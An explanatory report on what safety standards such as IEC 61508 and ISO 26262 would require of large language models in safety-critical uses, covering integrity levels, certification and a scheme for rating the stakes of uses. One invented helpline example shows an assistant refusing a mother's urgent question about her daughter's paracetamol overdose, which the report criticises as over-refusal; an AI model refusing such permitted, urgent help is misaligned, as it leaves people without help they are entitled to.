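# Deploying large language models in safety-critical settings: what compliance with safety standards would require

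## Safety standards and language models: the background

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces an answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness. Companies and public bodies are using LLMs, or proposing to use them, in safety-critical settings, where a failure can lead to death, serious injury or major damage. Examples include sorting patients by urgency, crisis support, driving, aviation and the control of industrial plant. Engineers in most of these fields already work under safety standards developed for valves, relays and conventional software. Those standards depend on someone being able to write down in advance what the system must do and then check that it does so, which is difficult with an LLM.

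Many other safety standards derive from IEC 61508, which is published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The 2010 edition is in force and a new one should follow in early 2027, according to *What is IEC 61508?*, a page from an industry group called the 61508 Association. The standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep people safe. Examples in a basic guide (IEC, 2004) include emergency shut-down in chemical plants, railway signalling, fly-by-wire flight controls and "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety". The standard can therefore apply to a program that only gives advice.

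### The vocabulary, on a pressure vessel

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report that gives information and sets no requirements, adopts the IEC 61508 definition of harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In practice, engineers describe it as a state of the system that can lead to harm in the wrong circumstances, such as gas in a steel vessel at close to the pressure the wall can hold. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The hazard is the same whether the vessel stands in an empty field or beside a canteen, but the risk is much greater beside the canteen.

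A safety function is meant to achieve or maintain a safe state. IEC (2022), in an overview of the standard, gives the example of a valve on a pressure vessel that should open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. It includes the valve, its pressure sensor and the logic between them. A thicker wall would also make rupture less likely, but it isn't part of functional safety because it doesn't respond to inputs. IEC's 2004 guide makes the same distinction between a sensor that cuts off an overheating motor and insulation that tolerates the heat. The guide also prioritises removing hazards through design over adding functions to contain them.

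Every safety function needs two kinds of requirement. The hazard analysis determines what the function must do. In IEC's example, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The risk assessment determines how reliably the function must work, and in this example it must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. If the unprotected vessel would kill someone about once in 10 years, that reduction lowers the rate to once in 1,500 years. The valve may therefore fail on at most one in 150 demands, or about 0.7%, where a demand is an occasion on which the system must act correctly to prevent harm.

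### What a safety standard requires

The work begins with a hazard analysis covering the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The software requirements follow from this analysis. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a checklist for assessors, calls for requirements that are complete, unambiguous and individually testable, at every level of stringency. They must cover all modes of operation, including what happens when an input is invalid or late. Each requirement must also be traceable, which means that someone who reads the figure "2 seconds" should be able to follow it back to the hazard that made it necessary and forward to the test that showed the valve meets it.

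Change control requires the team to analyse what a change could affect before making it. The team keeps the requirements, source code, test results and development tools under version control, and it must be able to rebuild earlier versions exactly.

Finally, an independent assessor reviews the result, and the degree of independence required grows with the stakes. The 61508 Association's checklist recommends at least a person who took no part in the work at the lowest level, and a separate organisation at the highest. In between, the choice depends partly on how novel the technology is and how little experience the developer has with similar designs. Both factors would favour the stricter option for an LLM. *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), from the testing and certification company Intertek, adds that the standard calls for several assessments over the life of a project,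 so a single audit at the end does not meet it.

Some evidence supports putting so much effort into the early paperwork. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. IEC's overview breaks them down by primary cause: 44% specification, 20% changes after commissioning, 15% design and implementation, 15% operation and maintenance, and 6% installation. With only 34 cases, the percentages are rough, and none of the cases involved a language model. Still, the two largest causes, specification and later changes, are especially difficult for anyone who deploys an LLM.

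### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades dependability in four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. A SIL applies to a safety function, so calling something "a SIL 2 computer" is imprecise without stating the computer's safety function. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces the failure figures below from the 2010 edition of the standard. The risk reduction bands come from IEC's overview.

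| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | over 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to under 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

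The valve's factor of 150 is near the bottom of SIL 2. The failure column to use depends on how often the function is needed. In low demand mode, it is needed no more than once a year, as with a household smoke alarm. A function needed more often is in high demand mode, and one that holds the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation is in continuous mode.

The difference between the low-demand and high-demand targets is large for systems that the public uses. A hypothetical text-based triage assistant for a health helpline might receive one message an hour that describes a true emergency. That is high demand, so even SIL 1 would require fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which here means fewer than one missed emergency in 100,000. Someone who read the low-demand column by mistake would conclude that SIL 1 allows missing nearly one emergency in ten.

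### Random and systematic failure

Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out, such as when the coil that moves a valve burns out or a seal degrades. Engineers can estimate from failure records how often this will happen across a large number of valves.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documents, and only a change to one of these can eliminate it. Suppose someone enters the valve's trigger pressure as 26 bar instead of 2.6. Every valve with that setting will always stay shut at 2.6 bar. Adding a second identical valve helps if a coil burns out, but not if the setting is wrong, because both valves have the same setting.

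Designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random failures. As systems became more complex, systematic failures came to dominate, and IEC gives this as the reason for having SILs. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic, and IEC 61508 deals with them largely by grading the rigour of the work. The 61508 Association's checklist quotes an informal scale with three grades. The lowest covers methods with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as field trials or black-box testing (testing by inputs and outputs alone) based on judgement. The middle grade covers tests or analyses with objective criteria, such as a measure of how much of the code they exercised. The highest covers systematic reasoning, such as formal proof. SIL 1 and 2 call for at least the lowest grade, SIL 3 for the middle grade where available, and SIL 4 for the highest available.

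Developers could already run black-box tests on an LLM, so the lowest grade does not look difficult to meet. Achieving the properties that the work is meant to ensure is harder. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists the 16 properties that software should have under the standard, including completeness, freedom from ambiguity, simplicity and understandability, predictability, repeatability, a defined configuration and the ability to be safely modified. The post is about code written by AI, but the list is just as useful for a model that answers people directly.

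### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, a network with (typically) billions of adjustable numbers computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces a stop signal.

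Suppose the triage assistant is answering a message about chest pain and has written "You should call". For simplicity, assume there are only three possible continuations, each a single token. At T = 1, their probabilities are 90% for "an ambulance", 8% for "your doctor" and 2% for "a friend". Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "an ambulance" to about 99.2%, while raising T to 2 lowers it to 69%. Later tokens build on the one drawn, so if the model draws "your doctor", the patient may well receive a well-written paragraph about booking an appointment.

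The numbers in the network come from training. The model provider, the company that trains the LLM, first adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text. It then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. Nobody has to write a rule that chest pain calls for an ambulance. If the model behaves as though there were such a rule, that behavior comes from regularities in the training material.

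### Why this troubles the standards

ISO/IEC's report, which covers machine learning in general, notes that developers rely less on a specification and more on the data that define the behaviour. A deployer, the organisation that builds the model into a product, can write requirements for the model's answers, and some can be quite exact. But it cannot completely describe what the model will do with every message a frightened person might type, so there is no complete specification to trace or test against.

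The output also varies, even when the same message is sent again. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness by making the software always choose the most probable token. Small differences can remain, because the order in which a busy server adds up its numbers can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. Even if a deployer achieved perfect repeatability, so that the same message always got the same answer, the deployer still could not predict the answer to a new message. Safety depends on predictability, which is harder to achieve than repeatability.

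Language models are also hard to predict because small changes in wording can change their output. "Tight chest" and "feels like someone sitting on me" may describe the same heart attack but draw different advice, and a spelling mistake or an irrelevant detail can also change the advice. An engineer who has tested the valve at 2.5 and 2.7 bar has good reason to trust it at 2.6, because pressure is a single scale and the trigger is a known point on it. Sentences have no such scale, so it is much harder to tell which other inputs a passed test covers.

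LLMs also produce fluent false statements, often called hallucinations. A failure rate means little without the use and the protection around it (the pressure valve may fail once in 150 demands and still comply). *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) is therefore too quick to treat the rate of hallucinations as reason enough to keep the models out of surgical robots, nuclear reactors and planes. A better argument is that a false answer can read exactly like a true one, so the person relying on it has no sign that the model has failed.

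The deployer usually cannot inspect a model's training data. ISO/IEC warns that a model will be wrong where its data omit important cases, and that having mostly common cases in the data steers it away from rare but real ones. Emergencies are often among these rare cases. Change control requires being able to freeze a model and rebuild earlier versions, but a deployer who uses a model on the provider's servers may be unable to do either.

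An engineer can read the valve's logic line by line, but cannot follow a language model's reasoning by reading its billions of numerical parameters. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help a reviewer, but the written steps may not be the ones that determined the answer.

An LLM's errors resemble both systematic and random failures. They are systematic in origin, because no part has worn out and a second copy of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. Yet an error may appear in three runs out of a hundred, which looks random and leads people to quote a failure rate. That rate holds for the messages in the test and may change if the callers or their phrasing change.

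Well before LLMs were in wide use, specialists disagreed about whether evidence of how a system behaves can replace the disciplined construction that safety standards rely on. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommended that the standard cover functions that nobody can fully specify, under separate requirements, and that it allow machine learning only in components, never end to end. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argued that choosing safety measures by safety integrity level (SIL) can hardly work for machine learning, and proposed structured arguments backed by evidence. ISO/IEC notes that some standards forbid AI.

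### Three relations between AI and a safety function

How much of this matters depends on where the model sits. ISO/IEC's report distinguishes three arrangements.

- **AI inside the safety function.** The AI itself does the protecting. In the invented helpline, the LLM decides whether a message is an emergency, and every difficulty above applies in full.
- **A non-AI function guarding AI-controlled equipment.** An LLM might adjust the settings of a chemical process while the conventional valve still opens at 2.6 bar, whatever the model has done. On the helpline, a fixed list of danger phrases could send a message straight to a nurse. This guard is weaker than the valve, because pressure is something a sensor can measure and urgency has to be read out of language.
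- **AI used to develop the function.** An LLM drafts the valve's control code or the helpline's list of phrases, and people check the product before anyone relies on it. Once in service the function contains no LLM.

The report also gives an example of a finer scale of usage levels. The scale separates AI that can make automated decisions from AI that cannot, such as AI used only for diagnostics, and it has a level for AI outside the safety function that still affects it indirectly. ISO/IEC's example of the indirect case is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If an LLM runs the process so close to its limits that the pressure reaches 2.6 bar once a month instead of once every five years, the valve moves from low demand to high demand, even though the valve itself is unchanged. Its designers must then meet the targets in a different column of the SIL table.

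## What can comply: the answer, the system or the organisation

A deployer that says its triage assistant "complies" could mean that the replies follow a medical guideline, that the whole service meets a safety standard, or that the company has a certified way of managing AI. Companies sometimes offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

| What complies | Example, for the invented helpline | Who can check it | Evidence that counts |
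|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | "This reply follows the chest pain guideline" | Anyone competent to apply the rule who has the reply and the facts of the case | The text, compared with the rule |
| A system in a stated use | "The service sends callers with heart attack symptoms to an ambulance quickly and reliably enough" | An independent assessor with access to the design, the records and the running service | Hazard analysis, traceable requirements, test results, records from use |
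| An organisation | "The company manages its AI work as ISO/IEC 42001 requires" | An accredited certification body | Policies, procedures and proof that staff follow them |

### Scoring an answer against the law

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Compliance*, tried to automate the check of single pieces of text against the EU's AI Act and its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They treated each law as a tree of provisions and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write two short cases based on each path from the root to a tip, one that the law prohibits and one that it permits. This produced 2,696 cases, half for training and half for testing. A model under test had to label each case "prohibited" or "permitted", so guessing would score about 50%.

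Six general-purpose models scored between 56% and 60% on the AI Act and between 64% and 66% on the GDPR. A small model the researchers trained for the task reached 66.86% on the AI Act and 77.27% on the GDPR. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may well do better.

The test itself may be part of the difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the cases to fit their labels, yet it scored only 59% and 64% when labelling them itself. Either judging a case is much harder than writing one to fit a label, or many of the labels are doubtful. Three doctoral students rated 100 of the cases for fit with the law, coherence and relevance, and their average ratings were above 95%. This is a weaker check than having lawyers label the cases without seeing the existing labels.

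Suppose 1% of the invented helpline's replies broke a rule, and an automatic judge assessed both good and bad replies correctly 67% of the time. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge would catch 67 of the 100 bad ones and miss 33. It would also flag 3,267 good ones, so a person reviewing the flagged replies would find a real breach in only about one in fifty.

Even a perfect judge would leave much of compliance unproved. Hu and colleagues had models label written cases rather than score an assistant's own replies to real people. A check on real replies would cover only those replies, and the assistant may answer the same message differently tomorrow. Much of the AI Act concerns things no reply can contain, such as the risk management, logs and human oversight it requires for high-risk systems.

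Scoring a model over many answers gives a broader picture than checking a single answer. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) argued that the EU AI Act lacks a clear technical interpretation, so they translated its requirements into measurable ones and built a set of benchmarks for LLMs. But a model is only one component of a product, and its score leaves out whatever the deployer builds around it.

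### Testing the finished application

On 14 October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced a scheme that tests finished LLM applications, such as chatbots and summarisation tools. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the tests can measure whether answers are correct, factually consistent and relevant to the context. They can also measure toxicity and the quality of summaries. The customer receives an independent evaluation of strengths and areas for improvement.

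The finished application is the right thing to test for a safety claim, because the deployer's data, instructions and filters all affect the reply, as does any system that retrieves documents for the model. Two helplines could use the same model and get very different results.

The measures are less well suited to the purpose. None of those in Biometric Update's list covers how long a reply took, what the caller did next or what happened when the service went down. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers testing against "defined, measurable criteria" but names no safety standard, so a good result does not necessarily mean that anyone has traced the criteria to hazards. BSI also sells an assessment of how well a company controls the risks of an AI product, and this one leads to a certificate. The assessment draws on two general risk management frameworks, neither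 of which sets a failure target for a safety function as IEC 61508 does.

The invented helpline could get more from such a test by supplying its own criteria. For instance, the reply to every message describing chest pain that spreads to the arm must tell the sender to call an ambulance, in its first sentence and within 10 seconds. If BSI tested the system against that criterion, and the helpline had stated in advance how many failures it could tolerate, the result would be evidence about that system in a stated use. An assessor would still want to see the hazard analysis, the design and the change control.

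Franziska Weindauer, head of TÜV AI.Lab, has called for a mandatory external acceptance test before a company releases a new chatbot, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). TÜV companies sell AI testing, so they would gain from such a rule. The test could catch general faults, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use at release. Testers can't know whether people will ask it about recipes or chest pain, so a deployer would still have to test its own service.

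### Certifying the organisation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, procedures and safeguards that govern how an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. Outside certification bodies audit the organisation, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the auditors.

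IBM holds an ISO 42001 certificate for the management system behind Granite, its family of open language models. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the process took under three months and that the auditor, Schellman, found no non-conformities. The audit covered IBM's practices in training, testing and data governance, according to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*.

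IBM's publicity has sometimes blurred the difference between certifying a process and certifying a product. Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, call the new models "the world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification" and recommend them for high-stakes and mission-critical settings. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* is more exact and attributes the certification to the management system. The same page includes instructions for verifying Granite 5.0 models. A certified process can reasonably outlast several models, but test results for one version would not carry over to the next.

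The difference matters to a deployer because an audit of IBM's management system doesn't require anyone to measure how often Granite misses a heart attack on a helpline IBM doesn't know about. *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, explains that a certificate for managing food safety does not certify the food, rule out a recall or show that the auditor has verified full compliance with the law. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management system standard, so the same limits should apply.

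IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC 42001 both rely heavily on process, but IEC 61508 attaches the process to a particular safety function, such as opening a valve at 2.6 bar. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation whatever its AI is for, so a company could be certified without ever having defined a safety function.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't establish that a provider of high-risk AI has the quality management system required by the EU AI Act either. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) introduces a separate standard, BS EN 18286, for that system. BSI describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for good governance across an organisation.

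### Two meanings of "safe"

AI laboratories mostly use "safety" to mean that a model declines to produce harmful content. Hu and colleagues formally define the usual check, in which a verifier compares a prompt, a reply or both with a fixed list of undesirable categories, such as hate speech and misinformation, and labels the text safe or unsafe. IBM uses the word in this sense when it cites Granite's safety policy and safety benchmark results. "Hazard" also changes meaning. An engineer would use it for something like a pressure vessel, but Llama Guard, a content filter from Meta, sorts text into 14 "hazards" that include violence and child exploitation.

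People who run industrial plants generally start with the engineer's meaning of "safety". CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, have issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment works. The guidance always uses "safety" on its own to mean functional safety. It advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The reasons given are that the models may be unreliable and can hallucinate, problems that a better content filter wouldn't solve.

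A model can do very well on content safety and fail completely on functional safety. An assistant that refused every message would never produce harmful content, but it would also never tell anyone in an emergency to go to hospital. Conversely, an assistant might recognise every emergency within seconds and still write insults when asked. The insults might be a good reason to fix or withdraw it, but they would not be a failure of its safety function.

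Hu and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence that skill at one kind of safety check doesn't carry over to another. Llama Guard scored about 48% on both laws, no better than guessing, although another guard model, RSafe, roughly matched the general-purpose models. They also sorted four existing content-safety datasets by chapter of the AI Act, and most of the material fell under prohibited practices and penalties rather than the long chapter of requirements for high-risk systems. None of this tested functional safety, so it shows only that passing a content filter may mean little outside the categories the filter covers.

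### Four invented answers

The following four exchanges with the helpline are all invented. A filter looking for harmful content would probably pass every reply.

A man with back pain asks a helpline's assistant what he can take. The assistant suggests ibuprofen at the ordinary dose, in line with the helpline's back pain guideline. He has chronic kidney disease, which ibuprofen can make worse. His record mentions it, but the helpline's software never passed the record to the model. A checker who compared the reply only with the guideline would mark it correct. To catch the error, the checker would also need the record, or a fuller rule requiring the assistant to ask about kidney disease before suggesting the drug.

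A woman tells an assistant that her chest is tight and her left arm aches. The assistant tells her to call an ambulance, but the servers are overloaded and the message takes 11 minutes to arrive. By then she has closed the page and gone to lie down. A test that checks only the wording would pass this reply. The requirement should therefore include a deadline, as the valve's requirement includes the 2 seconds. The deadline would be far shorter for an assistant that helps to drive a car.

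A mother tells an assistant that her daughter has swallowed about twenty paracetamol tablets and asks how many are dangerous. The assistant kindly replies that it can't discuss harmful doses. The model provider may have trained the model to decline such questions because someone planning self-harm might ask them too. But the daughter may need urgent treatment even if she feels well, so the assistant should have helped. Refusing a request that should be met is called over-refusal. A reviewer using an overdose guideline would spot this failure, but one using a list of forbidden topics might approve the reply.

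A father asks about his baby's fever. The assistant answers that a baby under three months old should go to hospital now, and that fluids and rest are usually enough for an older one. His daughter is eleven weeks old. He thinks of her as three months old, so he follows the advice for older babies. The reply is accurate, but a service that asked for her date of birth and then gave a single instruction would probably have prevented the mistake. Only tests with real users can show how often people misread correct answers like this.

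The model provider could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout all four exchanges.

### The claim a safety-critical deployment needs

Anyone deploying an LLM in a safety-critical setting needs the claim about the system. For the invented helpline, the claim might cover one numbered version of the service, used by adults writing in English about new symptoms. It would say that when a message describes a likely heart attack, the caller receives and understands, within 30 seconds, an instruction to call an ambulance. It would also state a maximum failure rate. An assessor can test each part of this claim and find it false, which isn't possible with a claim as vague as "our model is safe".

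Good scores for individual answers aren't enough to support this claim, because the service depends on more than the text. Suppose that in emergencies the helpline's text is right 99% of the time, that 98% of the right replies arrive in time, and that callers understand 95% of those as intended. The service then works in 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92.2%, of emergencies. With one emergency an hour, we would expect a failure roughly every four days going by the text scores alone, but the service would fail nearly twice a day. Both rates are far above the one in 100,000 that SIL 1 would require.

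Adding a management certificate doesn't change any of the three percentages. EU law also treats the two questions separately, at least for high-risk biometric systems that undergo outside assessment. Biometric Update reports that BSI's pilot assessment for these systems leads to a certificate for the technical documentation and a separate attestation for the provider's quality management.

Both kinds of evidence can still support the claim about the system. Answer scores help to estimate the 99% if the test messages resemble callers' messages. A well-run management system makes it more likely that someone measures the other two percentages, and that the public uses the version that the testers measured.

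## Judging how high the stakes of a use are

How much evidence a claim needs depends on what happens if the claim is false. One model might leave an allergy out of a summary that a doctor checks against the record, and also suggest a wrong insulin dose that a patient injects a minute later. Even if its error rate is the same in both jobs, the second needs far more testing. A deployer should therefore rate the stakes of each use separately before choosing standards or tests.

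### Six factors

The scheme below isn't an official one. It borrows from standards for cars, aircraft and weapons, and grades each factor from 1 to 3.

| Factor | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: the worst harm that one wrong answer could credibly cause | An injury that heals | One death or permanent injury | Several deaths in one event |
| Exposure: the share of uses in which a wrong answer could do that harm | Under 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Over 1 in 10 |
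| Correction: the time and means to catch the error first | Ample time and independent information | Short time, or information that people may not look at | Almost no time, or nobody who would notice |
| Role: whether the output informs or acts | One source among several for a person who decides | The main basis for a person's decision | Takes effect without anyone deciding |
| Vulnerability: the state of the person relying on the output | Trained professional | Ordinary adult | Someone ill, frightened, very young or in crisis |
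| Reach: how many people could meet the same fault before someone fixes it | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 |

Severity covers the harm from a single event, including how many people it hurts, while reach covers how many times the same failure can occur. An explosion that kills five people is one event, so severity accounts for all five deaths. A chatbot that gives the same bad advice to five people in five cities causes five events, and only reach reflects that. Reach matters more for software than for staff. A tired nurse who misjudges chest pain affects the callers on her shift, while a model that misreads a particular phrase can fail everyone who uses that phrase until somebody changes the system.

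### Comparison with the car industry's ratings

Three of the factors closely resemble the three variables that ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, uses to determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the SILs of IEC 61508 as one-dimensional, because they involve only the probability of failure.

The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, reproduces the standard's tables in a study of automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Together, the three ratings give either a letter from A, the least demanding, to D, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is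 enough.

For classes of 1 and above, the table is equivalent to adding the class numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM. Adding the numbers makes sense if each step up multiplies the risk by a similar amount. NHTSA used an older edition of the standard than the current one, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which ISO has marked for revision.

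In one of NHTSA's examples, a car leaves its lane at high speed and hits a solid object. The crash could kill (S3), cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in that situation (E4), and the driver cannot recover in time (C3), so the hazard gets ASIL D. The C3 rating is for a driver who isn't paying attention. Owner's manuals warn against this, but the analysts had seen reports of drivers doing it anyway and rated the inattentive driver as a separate case. One study they cite found that a disengaged driver took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, while others suggest that attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road. An analysis of a chatbot should likewise not assume that people check important information just because a line under the chatbot tells them to.

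The method can also give a low rating to a potentially fatal hazard. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) worked through a case in which adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, fails to slow down on a tight motorway exit. The crash could kill (S3), but cars are seldom on such exits (E2), and the standard's examples treat the loss of a driver aid as easy to handle (C0 or C1). The resulting rating is QM, so the hazard falls outside the safety process. The final rating might still be higher, because the standard uses the worst case across driving situations. Van Eikema Hommes could not tell what evidence supported the assumption that drivers would cope.

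Van Eikema Hommes recommends using severity alone where nobody has statistically valid figures for the other risk factors. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, already does this. The American defence standard MIL-STD-882E combines severity with the software's degree of autonomy, and the role factor comes from that standard. But a person in the loop doesn't always lower the risk. Pilots sharing control with automation have sometimes lost track of which mode it was in, with hazardous results.

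ISO 26262 accounts for vulnerability only in part, through its controllability criterion, which covers whether the people involved can react in time. It doesn't account for reach, so a hazard gets the same letter rating whether ten cars share the faulty software or a million do.

### A procedure for rating a use

1. Describe the use in one sentence: who asks, who reads the answer and what happens next. If a product has several uses, rate each one.
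2. Add the misuses that a sensible person would expect, and rate them as uses in their own right.
3. Consider answers that are wrong, late, missing or refused, and rate the worst case.
4. Grade the six factors without giving credit for filters, checkers or other safeguards. NHTSA's analysts also left these out at this stage, since the rating is supposed to determine which safeguards the system needs.
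5. Where there are no data, enter a best guess, then repeat the exercise with a 3 and see whether the answer changes.
6. Add the grades to compare uses. Treat any use with a severity of 3 as high-stakes, whatever its total.

The total is only good for ranking. It can't be converted into a SIL or a failure rate.

### Eight uses compared

The grades below are judgements, and they apply only to the use as described. Most of the exposure and reach grades are guesses.

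| Use | Severity | Exposure | Correction | Role | Vulnerability | Reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle voice control: the driver asks for a lane change or a stop and the car obeys | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| Crisis conversation: someone with suicidal thoughts talks to a general-purpose chatbot | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Patient-facing triage: the invented helpline | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
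| Insulin dosing: an app suggests a dose and the patient injects it | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Emergency calls: the LLM suggests a priority to a call handler who is listening | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Pilots or air traffic controllers: the LLM suggests a response | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Clinical notes: a doctor reads a summary and can open the record | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
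| Control room: the LLM advises a plant operator during an alarm | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Vehicle voice control gets the highest grades because the LLM's output moves the car. A misheard instruction on a busy road could kill several people, an inattentive driver may not react in time, and one software update can put the same fault in every car of that model. The grades would be much lower if the LLM controlled only the radio and the heating.

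In a crisis conversation, the person may be alone with the chatbot, so nobody else would notice a bad answer. The role grade is 2 because the person still decides what to do, but one could argue for 3 because the chatbot's words can do harm directly.

The invented helpline receives one true emergency an hour. If it receives 20 messages an hour in total, emergencies are 5% of the traffic, which gives an exposure score of 2. Correction scores 3 because a patient who is wrongly told to rest may have no reason to doubt the advice until it is too late. With insulin, nearly every dose matters, but the patient can usually measure their blood sugar and often knows from experience what a normal dose looks like. If the app controlled a pump directly, correction and role would both rise to 3, bringing the total to 15.

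The call handler hears the caller and sees the LLM's suggestion, which keeps the scores for role and vulnerability at 1. If the LLM answered the calls and dispatched ambulances itself, the total would rise from 11 to 16, the same as for crisis conversations. Pilots and controllers also have training and other sources of information, but they may have only seconds to use them.

A doctor can check a clinical summary against the record, but the correction grade is 2 rather than 1 because nothing in the summary would make the doctor suspect an omission. In the control room, exposure is low because most shifts pass without a dangerous alarm, and reach is low because one plant has few operators.

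### How far the order depends on the weights

Crisis conversations score at least as high as triage, insulin dosing, emergency calls and clinical notes on every factor, so no choice of weights can rank them below any of these. Voice control ranks above crisis conversations unless vulnerability is given more weight than severity and role combined. If one accepts the grades, the top of the ranking therefore depends fairly little on the weights.

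The middle and bottom of the ranking are more sensitive to how the factors are weighted. Counting severity twice moves the pilots' assistant above emergency calls and ties the control room with clinical notes. The pilots' assistant would tie with crisis conversations only if severity had six times the weight of each of the other factors. Ranking by severity alone, as DO-178C does, puts voice control, the pilots' assistant and the control room in joint first place, with the five health uses tied below them.

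Triage and emergency calls tie at 7 when scored on only the three factors that resemble those of ISO 26262. Most people would probably say that advising a frightened patient directly is riskier than advising a trained call handler, and the other factors separate the two. The top four stay in the same order if every exposure grade is set to 3 to allow for the missing data.

Exposure also depends on how the use is defined. A company that rated its whole chatbot, rather than just the crisis conversations, could argue that those conversations are a tiny share of the traffic. Exposure would fall to 1 and the total to 14, even though the risk to a person in crisis would be the same. This is why the procedure is to rate each use separately.

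### Control rooms and the Purdue levels

Authorities have been especially blunt about the use with the lowest total. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025) warns that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Nine agencies from seven countries published it together that December.

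The guidance sorts AI applications by the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial plant's devices and networks into levels.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | A source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or help to maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including operators' screens | Early signs of faulty equipment |
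| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and AI agents for workflow; analysis of plant data |

The pressure valve from IEC's example would be at level 0 and its control logic at level 1. An error at either level can affect the equipment within seconds. At level 4, a wrong figure in a maintenance report may have no effect until someone reads it, possibly days later. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. They prefer designs that send data out without giving the AI system persistent access to the plant, so that a faulty or hijacked model can't reach the equipment.

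The word "typically" describes where companies use LLMs and is not a ban on using them at the lower levels. The guidance even lists recommendations to operators as a possible use of AI at level 3. The strong warning is about safety decisions. If an LLM in the control room made the decision instead of advising, its scores for correction and role would both rise to 3, and its total would rise from 9 to 12.

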